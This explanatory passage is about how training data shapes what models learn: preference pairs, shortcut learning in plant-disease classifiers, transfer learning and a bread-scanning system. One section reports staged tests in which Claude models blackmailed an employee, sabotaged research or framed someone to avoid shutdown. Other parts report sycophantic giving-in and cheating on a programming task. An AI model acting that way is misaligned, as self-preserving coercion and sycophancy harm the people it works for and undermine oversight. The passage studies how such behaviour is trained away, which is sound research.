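Developers of the most capable models have since moved further from the InstructGPT method. Lambert and Timbers observed that DPO had largely disappeared from leading training recipes, which now usually incorporate preferences through the scores in reinforcement learning. Several developers train separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and programming. They then train a general model on answers it writes itself, bringing its word probabilities closer to those of the relevant specialist. This resembles DAgger in driving, with the specialist model as the expert.

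Lambert and Timbers did not fully agree on why DPO went out of use. Lambert thought DPO mainly smooths out problems left by imitating other companies' models, and that leading developers have less need to imitate them. Timbers suspected fashion played a part. He pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which gained a lot from a traditional RLHF stage.

### What bad answers add

The Olmo 3 developers tested whether the worse answers in their pairs were useful. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, that averaged 70.3 over ten tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills. Further fine-tuning on the better answers alone lowered its average to 64.5, with a drop on every test. Using DPO instead, on the same answers each paired with a worse one, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

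Imitating the better answers did harm, which is surprising because they came from a model that averaged 83.2 on the same tests. The developers guessed that these answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen. The worse answers came from a model that averaged 35.1, but they still made the better ones useful again. However, the score for following instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

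De la Fuente and Conmy found another way that good demonstrations can do harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on responses written by GPT-4.1 and then rewritten either by GPT-4.1 or by Qwen3.5-4B itself. The model kept more of its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, when it trained on its own rewrites. Rewrites by the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered accuracy, but those by a larger Qwen model did about as little harm as the model's own. This suggests that demonstrations do less harm when they resemble the way a model already writes. However, GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the intended behaviour more strongly.

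A bad answer teaches the model little if it is nearly as good as the better one. For Olmo 3's chat version, the developers first tried to improve an older method by using a stronger judge and stronger models to write the answers, but the result was worse than with the old data. They suspected that most answers were now so good that the two in each pair hardly differed, so they always had weak models contribute answers and used the worst answer in each group as the bad example. More pairs did not always help, and adding extra programming prompts lowered programming scores.

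Reinforcement learning uses bad answers without pairing them with good ones. In GRPO, a common version, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero and the question has no effect.

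*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model writes several answers and trains only on those that pass a check. GRPO scored 8.2 percentage points higher. GRPO ignores questions whose answers are all right or all wrong, but this does not fully explain its lead, because a gap remained when the other method was given only questions with both right and wrong answers. Some of the lead may come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, and some from its drawing new answers from the model as the model changes.

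Developers can also use wrong answers to decide what to train on next. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge model that compares the trained model's responses with reference answers. For each failure, the judge records what went wrong, which skills are missing and what kind of examples might help. The developers then search a large collection for such examples, so the bad answer never becomes a training target.

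### What filters miss

Training on preference pairs teaches a model every consistent difference between the better and worse answers, including differences nobody intended to reward, such as length. Large models tend to write longer answers than small ones, and language models used as judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so training on such pairs makes a model wordy. To limit this, *Olmo 3* kept only the pairs in its conversational data whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

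Other differences don't show up in any single pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how Olmo 3 became more likely to give in to users who wrongly correct it. They asked the 7-billion-parameter chat version 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one.

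| Training of the Olmo 3 model | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 12% |
| Demonstrations, then DPO on all pairs | 32% |
| Demonstrations, then DPO on pairs from the large and small Qwen models only | 35% |
| The same Qwen pairs with "better" and "worse" swapped | 0.6% |

The pairs contained no clear examples of this behaviour. Only 4% involved a conversation with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, both answers did what the user asked and differed only in quality.

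The behaviour seems to have come from the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B gave in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of writers and found that the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explained about three-quarters of the variation in the results. Fine-tuning on the better answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so much of that increase came from the contrast between better and worse answers.

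Filtering the training data barely changed the rate. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, using a method that estimates which training examples cause a behaviour and that works well on some other behaviours. Swapping the labels worked, but it is impractical because it also trains the model to prefer the weaker model's answers on everything else. Drawing answers from many models is more promising. The pairs judged by GPT-4.1 came from 23 models, and they raised the rate less than half as much as the full set did.

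Demonstrations can carry over traits in a similar way, and in Google's Gemini models they seem to matter more than later training. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two pretrained Gemini models on demonstrations only ("SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning). The resulting models closely matched the released versions on a range of safety tests, including one that measured how often they cheated on a programming task. The researchers warned against assuming that this holds for other companies' models.

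Removing the demonstrations that contain an unwanted behaviour often fails to stop the trained model from showing it. Engels and Nanda investigated why in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026). The behaviours they studied included blackmail in a highly artificial test scenario and Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year was 2026. They fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 collection, using answers from different models. Both behaviours appeared when another Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers were the ones Olmo 3 had trained on.

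They then looked at the 734 prompts where at least one of the two sets of answers mentioned a date. Replacing the Gemini answers to these prompts with the Olmo 3 ones removed the doubts about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same two changes had the same effects on blackmail when applied to the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play. A third behaviour, expressing distress when users repeatedly called the model wrong, hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

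Engels and Nanda could not say exactly how the behaviours survived the deletions. The remaining answers might contain milder versions of the behaviours that a filter doesn't catch. They might also be typical of a certain kind of assistant, so that the model picks up that assistant's other habits. Either way, deleting an answer leaves the model without an example for that situation, while replacing it supplies a different one. Replacement requires a source of answers without the same fault, and that source may have other faults.

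## Why can the same examples teach different things?

Suppose a farmer wants a machine to separate straight cucumbers from crooked ones. She photographs 500 straight cucumbers in the morning and 500 crooked ones in the afternoon, labels them "good" and "bad", and trains a model on the pictures. The model could learn to recognise straight cucumbers, but it could equally well learn to recognise morning light, since either rule labels every picture correctly. Engineers would call the light rule a shortcut, because it fits the training examples through an incidental feature.

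At least four simple rules fit her photographs perfectly.

| Rule | Straight, morning | Crooked, afternoon | Straight, afternoon | Crooked, morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good if straight | good | bad | good | bad |
| Good if in morning light | good | bad | bad | good |
| Good only if both | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Good if either | good | bad | good | good |

She has pictures only for the first two columns, where the rules agree, so all four have the same loss. A held-out test can't separate them, because its pictures come from the same collection. Ten thousand more photographs taken on the same schedule wouldn't help either. This is called underspecification, which means that several rules fit the training examples equally well.

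The number of rules that fit the examples grows very quickly with the number of features. If cucumbers differ in ten yes-or-no features, far fewer than a photograph has, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds. Even if the farmer has labelled examples of 1,000 of them, each of the other 24 could have either label, which leaves 2²⁴ rules, or nearly 17 million.

Training still produces one particular model. Since the photographs don't determine which, the choice depends on the training procedure, including the design of the model and the parameter values it starts from. A model with only two parameters is enough to see how. Let its score for a cucumber be

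score = a × shape + b × light

where shape is +1 for straight and −1 for crooked, and light is +2 for morning and −2 for afternoon. Light gets the larger numbers because a change of light alters the whole picture. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability that the cucumber is good. The slopes for a and b are proportional to the inputs, so each training step changes b by twice as much as a.

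If both parameters start at zero, training eventually reaches a = 1 and b = 2. A straight cucumber then scores 1 + 4 = 5 in the morning, which gives a probability of 99.3%. In the afternoon it scores 1 − 4 = −3, a probability of 5%, so the machine rejects it.

If a starts at 3 instead, training reaches a = 3.4 and b = 0.8. A straight cucumber in the morning again scores 5, and the loss is the same on every photograph. But a straight cucumber in the afternoon now scores 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8, which is a probability of 86%, so the machine accepts it. Much longer training would make this model reject straight afternoon cucumbers too, because b keeps growing twice as fast as a. Developers usually set a network's starting values at random.

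### Equal scores from different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that large networks in several fields also depend on such accidents. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out examples.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic forecast. In the first weeks, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Both pairs fit the early case counts, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 4.5%. When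 they fitted such a model to simulated early cases, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection. They then tested all the copies on altered images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

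| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (spread) | Larger pretrained network: average accuracy (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread is the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points. For ResNet-50, it was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did not predict how well it would do on the altered ones. The larger network did much better on every test, but its copies still differed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

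Because only the seed changed between the copies of ResNet-50, the spread must come from arbitrary choices in training. The method cannot reveal a shortcut that every copy learns. Average accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 points, far more than the difference between copies, so most of the drop was common to all 50. Some of it may come from tendencies the copies share, and some from the images being harder to recognise. D'Amour and colleagues regard their method as cautious, finding only some of the possible differences between models.

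Researchers found similar differences in a medical system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. They compared ten versions that differed only in the random start of fine-tuning. Accuracy varied more between versions on a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. The versions could also differ in calibration, which is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Two of them were about equally well calibrated on four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one.

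Language models can differ in the stereotypes they rely on. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. The researchers then checked whether each version rated a sentence about, for example, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each occupation in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

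Chance matters less when a shortcut improves the held-out score. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. A doctor may have noticed something that the photograph does not show, so a model that uses the ink can classify more held-out pictures correctly than one that uses only the skin. Every well-trained copy should then learn to use the ink, so comparing copies trained with different seeds would not expose the problem. The dashboard light that an imitation-trained driving model wrongly relies on is the same kind of shortcut when the camera misses some of what the driver reacted to.

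### Plant diseases and eight background pixels

The farmer's mistake with the morning light has a close counterpart in PlantVillage, a public collection of more than 54,000 photographs of single leaves. Each picture has one of 38 labels, which name a crop and either a disease or "healthy". Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained networks on the collection and reached 99.35% accuracy on held-out pictures. They kept pictures they knew showed the same leaf together, in either the training set or the held-out set, so the network could not score well just by recognising a leaf.

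They also collected two small sets of pictures from other sources, such as the websites of agricultural advice services. Their best models got 31.40% right on the first set (121 pictures) and 31.69% on the second (119 pictures). Guessing would get 2.6%, so the networks had learned something useful about diseased leaves, but much less than you would expect from the held-out score.

Mohanty and colleagues had suspected that a network might pick up on lighting or on how the pictures were taken, so they also trained versions on grey pictures and on leaves with the background removed. Removing the background hardly changed the held-out score. A network trained on the cut-out leaves got the best result on the first outside set, but that was only 31%. The researchers concluded that more, and more varied, training data would be enough to raise accuracy substantially.

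Noyan (2022) doubted this in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*. He reduced each PlantVillage picture to eight pixels, four from the corners and four from the middles of the sides. These pixels show only the grey or black surface behind the leaf. He then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to identify the crop and disease from them alone. It was right on 49.0% of held-out pictures.

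The pixels contain no information about disease, so any accuracy above the 2.6% expected from guessing must come from how the pictures were taken. The photographers worked outdoors with one camera, on sunny and cloudy days. If they photographed many leaves with the same disease in one session, the lighting would differ from one disease to another. Noyan ran the same procedure on handwritten digits with plain backgrounds and got 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so the procedure does not produce high scores by itself.

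The eight-pixel test shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the networks of Mohanty and colleagues used it. Their check with cut-out leaves could not rule out a shortcut, because lighting and blur affect the leaf as well as the background. When Noyan gave his method a single number for how blurred each picture was, it got 11.7% right. When he measured the blur on the cut-out leaf alone, it still got 10.0% right.

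Ten years after the original study, a standard network still shows a similar drop in accuracy. In *Quantifying the reliability gap in cross-domain plant disease classification*, Xiang, Shi and Zhu (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on 21 of the PlantVillage categories. It scored 99.73% on held-out pictures and 32.05% on PlantDoc, a collection of leaf pictures from the internet and real fields. On PlantDoc, it still gave its chosen answer an average probability of about 80%, so a farmer would have had little warning that most of the answers were wrong.

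Xiang and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture contributed most to the network's answer. They chose pairs in which the network was confidently right about a PlantVillage picture and confidently wrong about a PlantDoc one. In these pairs, the most important area was the diseased spots in the PlantVillage pictures but the background in the PlantDoc ones. Because the pairs were selected this way, the maps illustrate how the network fails but don't measure how often it does so. Two simple methods of adjusting the network to the new pictures raised its accuracy to 34.3% and 36.6%, while a more elaborate one lowered it to 25.2%.

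Other recent results vary widely. *Multi-Crop Leaf Disease Recognition* (2026) reports a drop in F1 score from 98.91 to 11.46 between the same two collections. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many cases of a disease a model finds with how often it is right when it names that disease.

The design of the network seems to explain some of the variation. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) found that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, performed better on real-world pictures than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. *GreenAid*, a plant-disease paper from June 2026, cites a study of models trained on PlantVillage and tested on PlantDoc, in which changing only the model, from an ordinary vision transformer to a version made up of several specialised parts, raised the score from 48% to 68% without better photographs.

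### Boxed answers to questions outside mathematics

In language models, the text around an example can affect which rule the model learns. De la Fuente and Conmy demonstrated this with a deliberately trivial habit, putting the final answer in a box. They had GPT-4.1 write 150 simple mathematics problems with worked solutions, each ending in a boxed answer, and fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on them. From these examples, the model could learn to box only the answers to mathematics problems or to box every answer. They then asked it for gift ideas, facts, technical help and other things unrelated to mathematics.

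The model trained on the examples alone boxed 10.3% of these answers. In another version of the training texts, each solution began with a sentence in which the model says that it always puts its final answer in a box. The model trained on that version boxed 94.5%. The training texts were otherwise identical, so the added sentence must have caused the difference.

The model probably learns to begin its answers with the sentence, and then tends to continue consistently with it. Supplying the sentence at the start of an answer also made boxing more likely. A related model trained on solutions with the sentence in varying places boxed 95.6% of its answers, so the sentence does not have to come first. When the researchers left the boxed answer out of the loss, so that training never directly made the box more likely, the model still boxed 97.4%.

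They also tried opening sentences that had nothing to do with boxes.

| Sentence added to every training solution | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| Several neutral sentences | 21.5% to 24.7% |
| A promise to put full effort into every question | 44.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| A statement that the final answer always goes in a box | 94.5% |

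De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the 62.5%. They point out that the sentence may encourage the model to treat any request as a problem that needs a formatted answer, and so may not really be neutral. But every sentence they tried raised the rate above 10.3%, including the blandest. Stating the policy produced a rate at least 32 points higher than any of the other sentences did, so the policy accounts for only part of the rise from 10.3%.

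The examples don't determine which rule is correct. The researchers counted boxing everywhere as success because it stood in for habits a developer might want in every conversation, such as a customer-service assistant always identifying the company it works for. Someone building a mathematics tutor would probably prefer the model that boxed 10.3%.

A second experiment kept the advice the same but changed the reasons. In one set of examples, the model recommends carrying a harmless spider outside because the spider might be able to suffer. In the other, it recommends this to avoid a mess. Models trained on the first set expressed more concern for animals on new questions. This is partly to be expected, since only the first set trained them to write text expressing such concern. On programming and science questions where animals were irrelevant, these models answered normally.

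### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic met the same problem with much higher stakes. In staged tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour away. Claude Sonnet 4 made the harmful choice 22% of the time, averaged over scenarios of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

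They first had Claude write many similar scenarios and respond to them. They then used a language model to remove the responses that took the harmful option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on the remaining 10,000 or so. Every example showed good conduct in a situation very like the test, yet the rate of harmful choices fell only to 15%.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction before each scenario, telling the model to be open about what it was doing and to respect rules and human decisions. They deleted the instruction before training and again kept only the responses that avoided the harmful option. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often than the earlier ones, which tended to just carry on with the task. Training on the best set of these new responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much data lowered it to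 about 1%.

A third set of examples was quite different from the test. These were conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the model answers with a careful explanation. The model has no email account to misuse and no shutdown to avoid. Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of these conversations as from 85 million tokens of scenarios close to the test.

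| Training examples | Harmful choices in the staged tests |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

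The last row comes from a test of how the advice conversations were made. In the final step, Claude rewrote each response to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave. Leaving out this step removed most of the benefit even though the users' questions stayed the same, so the wording of the answers mattered a great deal.

It is less clear which part of the wording mattered. Rewriting an answer can change its tone, level of detail and advice as well as its reasons. Kutasov and colleagues think the ethical reasoning is what helps. The scenarios with added reasoning support this view, because both sets of responses avoided the harmful option, but the extra instruction could have changed the responses in other ways. The spider experiment controls more tightly for the advice given, but it measured expressed concern in a small model, which is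 very different from blackmail.

The staged tests can also make training look more successful than it was. Training on similar scenarios improved results on those tests but not on a broader automated audit, in which another program looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice conversations did best on the audit's overall measure. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on the similar scenarios, and it then almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

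A model's good conduct can depend on the name the AI is given. In a version of the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 made the harmful choice less often when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that under another name, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs in dramatic stories behave. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, most of which had nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a large, carefully made collection reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

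Some differences between models appear only after further training. De la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to behave better in similar tests. One had learned from example responses alone, and the other had first trained on documents about the principles behind them. After more training on harmless, unrelated examples, the first version lost as much as 88% of its improvement and the second 39%. They ran this comparison only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

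### What more varied examples can fix

The cucumber grader is easy to fix. A few straight cucumbers photographed in the afternoon and a few crooked ones photographed in the morning would eliminate every rule in the table except the intended one. Because these pictures separate shape from light, a handful of them would help more than thousands that repeat the original pairing.

Varied training examples also help with recognising plant diseases, up to a point. *AgriPath* (2026) compared convolutional networks trained on laboratory pictures, field pictures or both. Networks trained only on laboratory pictures scored above 96 out of 100 on laboratory pictures and below 7 on field pictures. Adding field pictures to the training raised the field score to between 70 and 75 and kept the laboratory score at about 97. This supports Mohanty and colleagues' view that variety would help a great deal.

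A network trained on both laboratory and field pictures could be using partly separate rules for the two kinds, rather than one general rule for recognising disease, and might fail again on a third kind. Networks trained only on field pictures scored up to 78.8 on field pictures, slightly better than those trained on both, but only about 13 on the much tidier laboratory pictures.

Adding pictures carelessly can also create a new shortcut. Noyan describes an extended version of PlantVillage with 58 categories. For 28 of them, all the pictures came from the laboratory, and for another 18 they all came from the field. A model could use the background to rule out many categories without examining the leaf.

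Developers can sometimes create the missing variety by editing pictures. Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, trained a network on a mixture of original PlantVillage pictures, leaves on black, and leaves on random backgrounds. It scored 98.97% on original pictures and 96.62% on leaves alone. With the leaf blacked out, it still scored 23.58%, compared with 6.7% for guessing among the 15 categories. Part of that score may come from the outline of the missing leaf. Changing the background also doesn't change the light on the leaf, so the method cannot remove the bias that Noyan found in the lighting. Molhi and colleagues did not test the network on pictures from real fields.

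Variety can help even when it seems irrelevant to the task. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety training used ordinary conversations, but the staged tests gave the model tools such as email. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to some training conversations. The tools were not useful for the users' requests, but the model's behaviour in the staged tests improved somewhat faster during training.

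All these remedies depend on someone having an idea of what could go wrong. Noyan recommends listing the conditions that might affect the pictures before taking any, then keeping them constant or varying them at random. Random order also covers conditions that nobody listed. If the farmer photographs her cucumbers in random order through the day, she breaks the link between grade and light, and any link between grade and dirt building up on the lens. She still won't have pictures of a variety she doesn't grow, and the rules that fit her collection can disagree about those cucumbers as much as before.

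## How is a trained system turned to a different task?

Koike built his melon grader from a network that had already learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet. Engineers call this transfer, which means using what a model learned on one task to perform another. It works because most of a network's parameters are used to describe the input, and the same description can be useful for many tasks.

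### Keeping the features and replacing the last layer

An image network works in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The second-to-last layer produces a list of features, numbers that measure things such as how curved an outline is or how yellow a surface is, though real features rarely match a single property that people have a word for. The last layer turns these features into an answer. For each possible answer, it multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant.

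Suppose a network measures a curvature of 0.9 and a yellowness of 0.1 in a crooked green cucumber. A last layer that detects crooked cucumbers might calculate 4 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 − 2 = 1.6, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability of 83%. A developer who wants to find overripe cucumbers can keep the features and train a new last layer. That layer might calculate 0 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1 − 3 = −2.4, which becomes a probability of 8%.

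ResNet-50, the standard image network from the plant disease studies, produces 2,048 features. A last layer that sorts cucumbers into the Koike family's nine grades would need 2,048 × 9 weights and 9 constants, or 18,441 numbers. A last layer for a new yes-or-no task, with one score for each answer, would need 2,048 × 2 + 2 = 4,098. The network's other parameters, about 23.5 million, can stay the same.

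Freezing those parameters also makes training fast. The developer runs each picture through the network once, stores its features and trains the last layer on them. The features of a thousand pictures come to about two million numbers, which a laptop can process in seconds.

The new layer can only use information that the features contain. If the features leave out yellowness because the first task did not require it, no choice of weights in the new layer will recover it.

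### Changing more of the model, or none of it

Fine-tuning the whole network avoids this limit because the network can develop features that its first task did not need. But a network with 23.5 million adjustable parameters may overfit when trained on only a few hundred pictures. Fine-tuning also takes much more memory. A common training method stores three extra numbers for every parameter it changes, so fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters requires storing 28 billion numbers.

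It takes fewer computing resources to freeze the model and train small modules added to it. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer adds a correction to some of the model's tables of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. To correct it, the developer trains one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, then multiplies them to get a correction the size of the original table. The two small tables together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. They fit in a separate file, so one copy of the model can serve many tasks with a different file for each.

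Language models can also take on a new task from a written instruction, without further training. The instruction becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the same parameters produce different output. The user can also include a few worked examples. The effect lasts only while the instruction stays in the text, and the model must already have learned most of what the task requires.

### How far features carry over

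Researchers already knew that image networks trained on very different tasks developed nearly the same first layer, which responds to edges and patches of colour, and that the last layer depended on the task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured where between these layers the features change from general to task-specific in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014).

"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. It then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to recognise the other half's categories. The first two layers worked almost as well for the new categories as for the old ones. Accuracy dropped slightly with three copied layers and more with four to seven.

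Part of that drop came from splitting the network rather than from changing the task. When Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network and retrained the rest on the same categories, accuracy still fell if they split the network in the middle. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the first training, and retraining the upper layers did not recover an equally good combination. This explained most of the loss at layers three to five. At layers six and seven, most of the loss came from features too specialised to the first task.

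Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss in accuracy. The resulting networks were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than networks trained only on the second half, even though that half contained plenty of pictures. Longer training does not explain the gain, because networks trained for just as long on the second half alone did not show the same improvement.

Features transferred less well when the tasks were less similar. A random split leaves some kinds of cat in each half, so what a network learns about tigers helps somewhat with tabby cats. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the frozen features did worse, though still better than those of a network with random, untrained parameters.

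Later work found that a model that does better on its first task is not always a better starting point for a second. *Does Optimal Source Task Performance Imply Optimal Pre-training for a Target Task?* (2021) compared networks saved at different points in their training on the first task. The networks that did best on the second task were not the ones saved when they performed best on the first. In one comparison, a network saved at its best on the first task did worse on the second than a network with no earlier training.

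### When earlier training hurts

Researchers call that last result negative transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a formal definition, which compares the same training method with and without the earlier data:

negative transfer gap = error on the new task with the earlier data − error without it

If a cucumber grader has a 25% error rate after pretraining on handwritten digits and a 20% error rate when trained from scratch, the gap is 5 percentage points, and pretraining made the grader worse. A negative gap means that pretraining helped.

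A model with a single parameter shows how earlier training can do harm. Suppose the first task left the parameter at 1, a fresh model starts at 0, and each training step on the new task moves the parameter halfway to its new correct value. After one step, each model's remaining error is half its starting distance from that value, so the previously trained model does worse than the fresh one if the new value is closer to 0 than to 1.

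| Correct value for the new task | Error of the fresh model | Error of the reused model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The reused model has the smaller error if the new value is above 0.5 and the larger error if it is below. More training steps shrink both errors towards zero, so the starting point matters most when training is short. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) analyses a less trivial case, transfer between two related tasks in very simple networks. As the tasks become more similar, transfer switches sharply from harmful to helpful.

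In larger networks, task similarity is only one of several factors that affect whether reusing a trained model helps or hurts. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) also lists the amount of labelled data for the new task and the method of adaptation. Reuse carries little risk when labelled examples are very scarce, because a model trained from scratch on them would perform poorly anyway. That alternative is much stronger when examples are plentiful. The adaptation methods that benefit most from a related first task also do the most damage when the first task is unrelated.

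Negative transfer offers little protection against unwanted uses. A user who notices it can train from scratch and be no worse off than if the first model had never existed. *Transferability in Deep Learning* suggests a simpler remedy, which is to pick one of the many other pretrained models whose original task was closer to the new one.

### From bread to cancer cells

One of the stranger cases of reuse began with BakeryScan, a scanner that recognises everything on a bakery customer's tray and adds up the bill. Brain, a small software company in Hyogo prefecture, developed it for Japanese bakeries, which sell up to a hundred kinds of unwrapped bread with no barcodes. New cashiers need months to learn them all.

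Researchers at the University of Hyogo, Brain's partner, chose its features by hand rather than training a deep network to learn them. In *A Study of Image Segmentation for Bread Recognition*, Miyoshi, Morimoto and Fujii (2011) photographed ten pieces each of 50 kinds of bread and calculated 80 numbers for each picture that described its shape, colour and texture. For each kind, their program looked for combinations of these numbers that barely changed from one piece to the next. It then assigned each new piece to the kind whose stable combinations the piece fitted best, and was right 96.2% of the time. An earlier version, which measured colour in three concentric rings, was right 86.2% of the time because toppings are not always in the middle.

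The commercial scanner measures 111 properties of each item and compares them with those of products the bakery has registered, according to Resona Foundation's *パン画像識別システム BakeryScan* ("Bread image recognition system BakeryScan"). When the match is uncertain, the cashier chooses from a few candidates, and the choice becomes a new labelled example. The software also learns from the examples which properties matter, so a new kind of bread requires no new programming, according to Brain's fact sheet for a regional business network.

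The underlying technology is not specific to bread. Brain had named it AI-Scan by the time the company was interviewed in 2016 for *AI for the Pastry Aisle*, an article from JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, and it was already being used to identify pills. Brain's slides for a government study group in 2017 also include apples at supermarket tills, wiring mistakes in jet engines, amulets on sale at a shrine, and 15.55 million images from an X-ray laser.

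Brain's cancer project began when a doctor contacted the company around 2017 and remarked that bread resembles cancer cells, according to Takitsubo's 2019 newspaper report, *AI bakeries know what you are buying for instant check-out*. Brain then began joint research with the Louis Pasteur Center for Medical Research in Kyoto, which led to Cyto-AiSCAN, a system that examines cells from urine. *The AI Pastry Scanner That's Now Fighting Cancer*, an article from the organisers of the CES technology trade show, says the system uses the same technologies as the bakery scanner but measures the nuclei of the cells.

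The developers therefore seem to have kept the general procedure, in which the program isolates an object, measures it and compares it with known examples. But the examples must have been new, because pictures of doughnuts don't show which cells are diseased. Someone who could recognise cancer had to label them, as Koike's mother did with the cucumbers.

CES gives the accuracy as 99% but cites no study. The figure would mean little unless we knew what share of the tested cells were diseased. If one cell in a hundred is diseased, a program that calls every cell healthy is also 99% accurate. A mistake by the bakery scanner led at worst to a wrong bill, and the scanner could leave doubtful cases to a cashier who knew the bread.

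### Language models that control robots

Adapting BakeryScan to cells took years of joint research. With current language models, a user can attempt a task much further from the original one by connecting the model to a new device and describing the goal.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised the model's skill at using a computer, including 3D design software. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that the fifth attempt was remarkably good.

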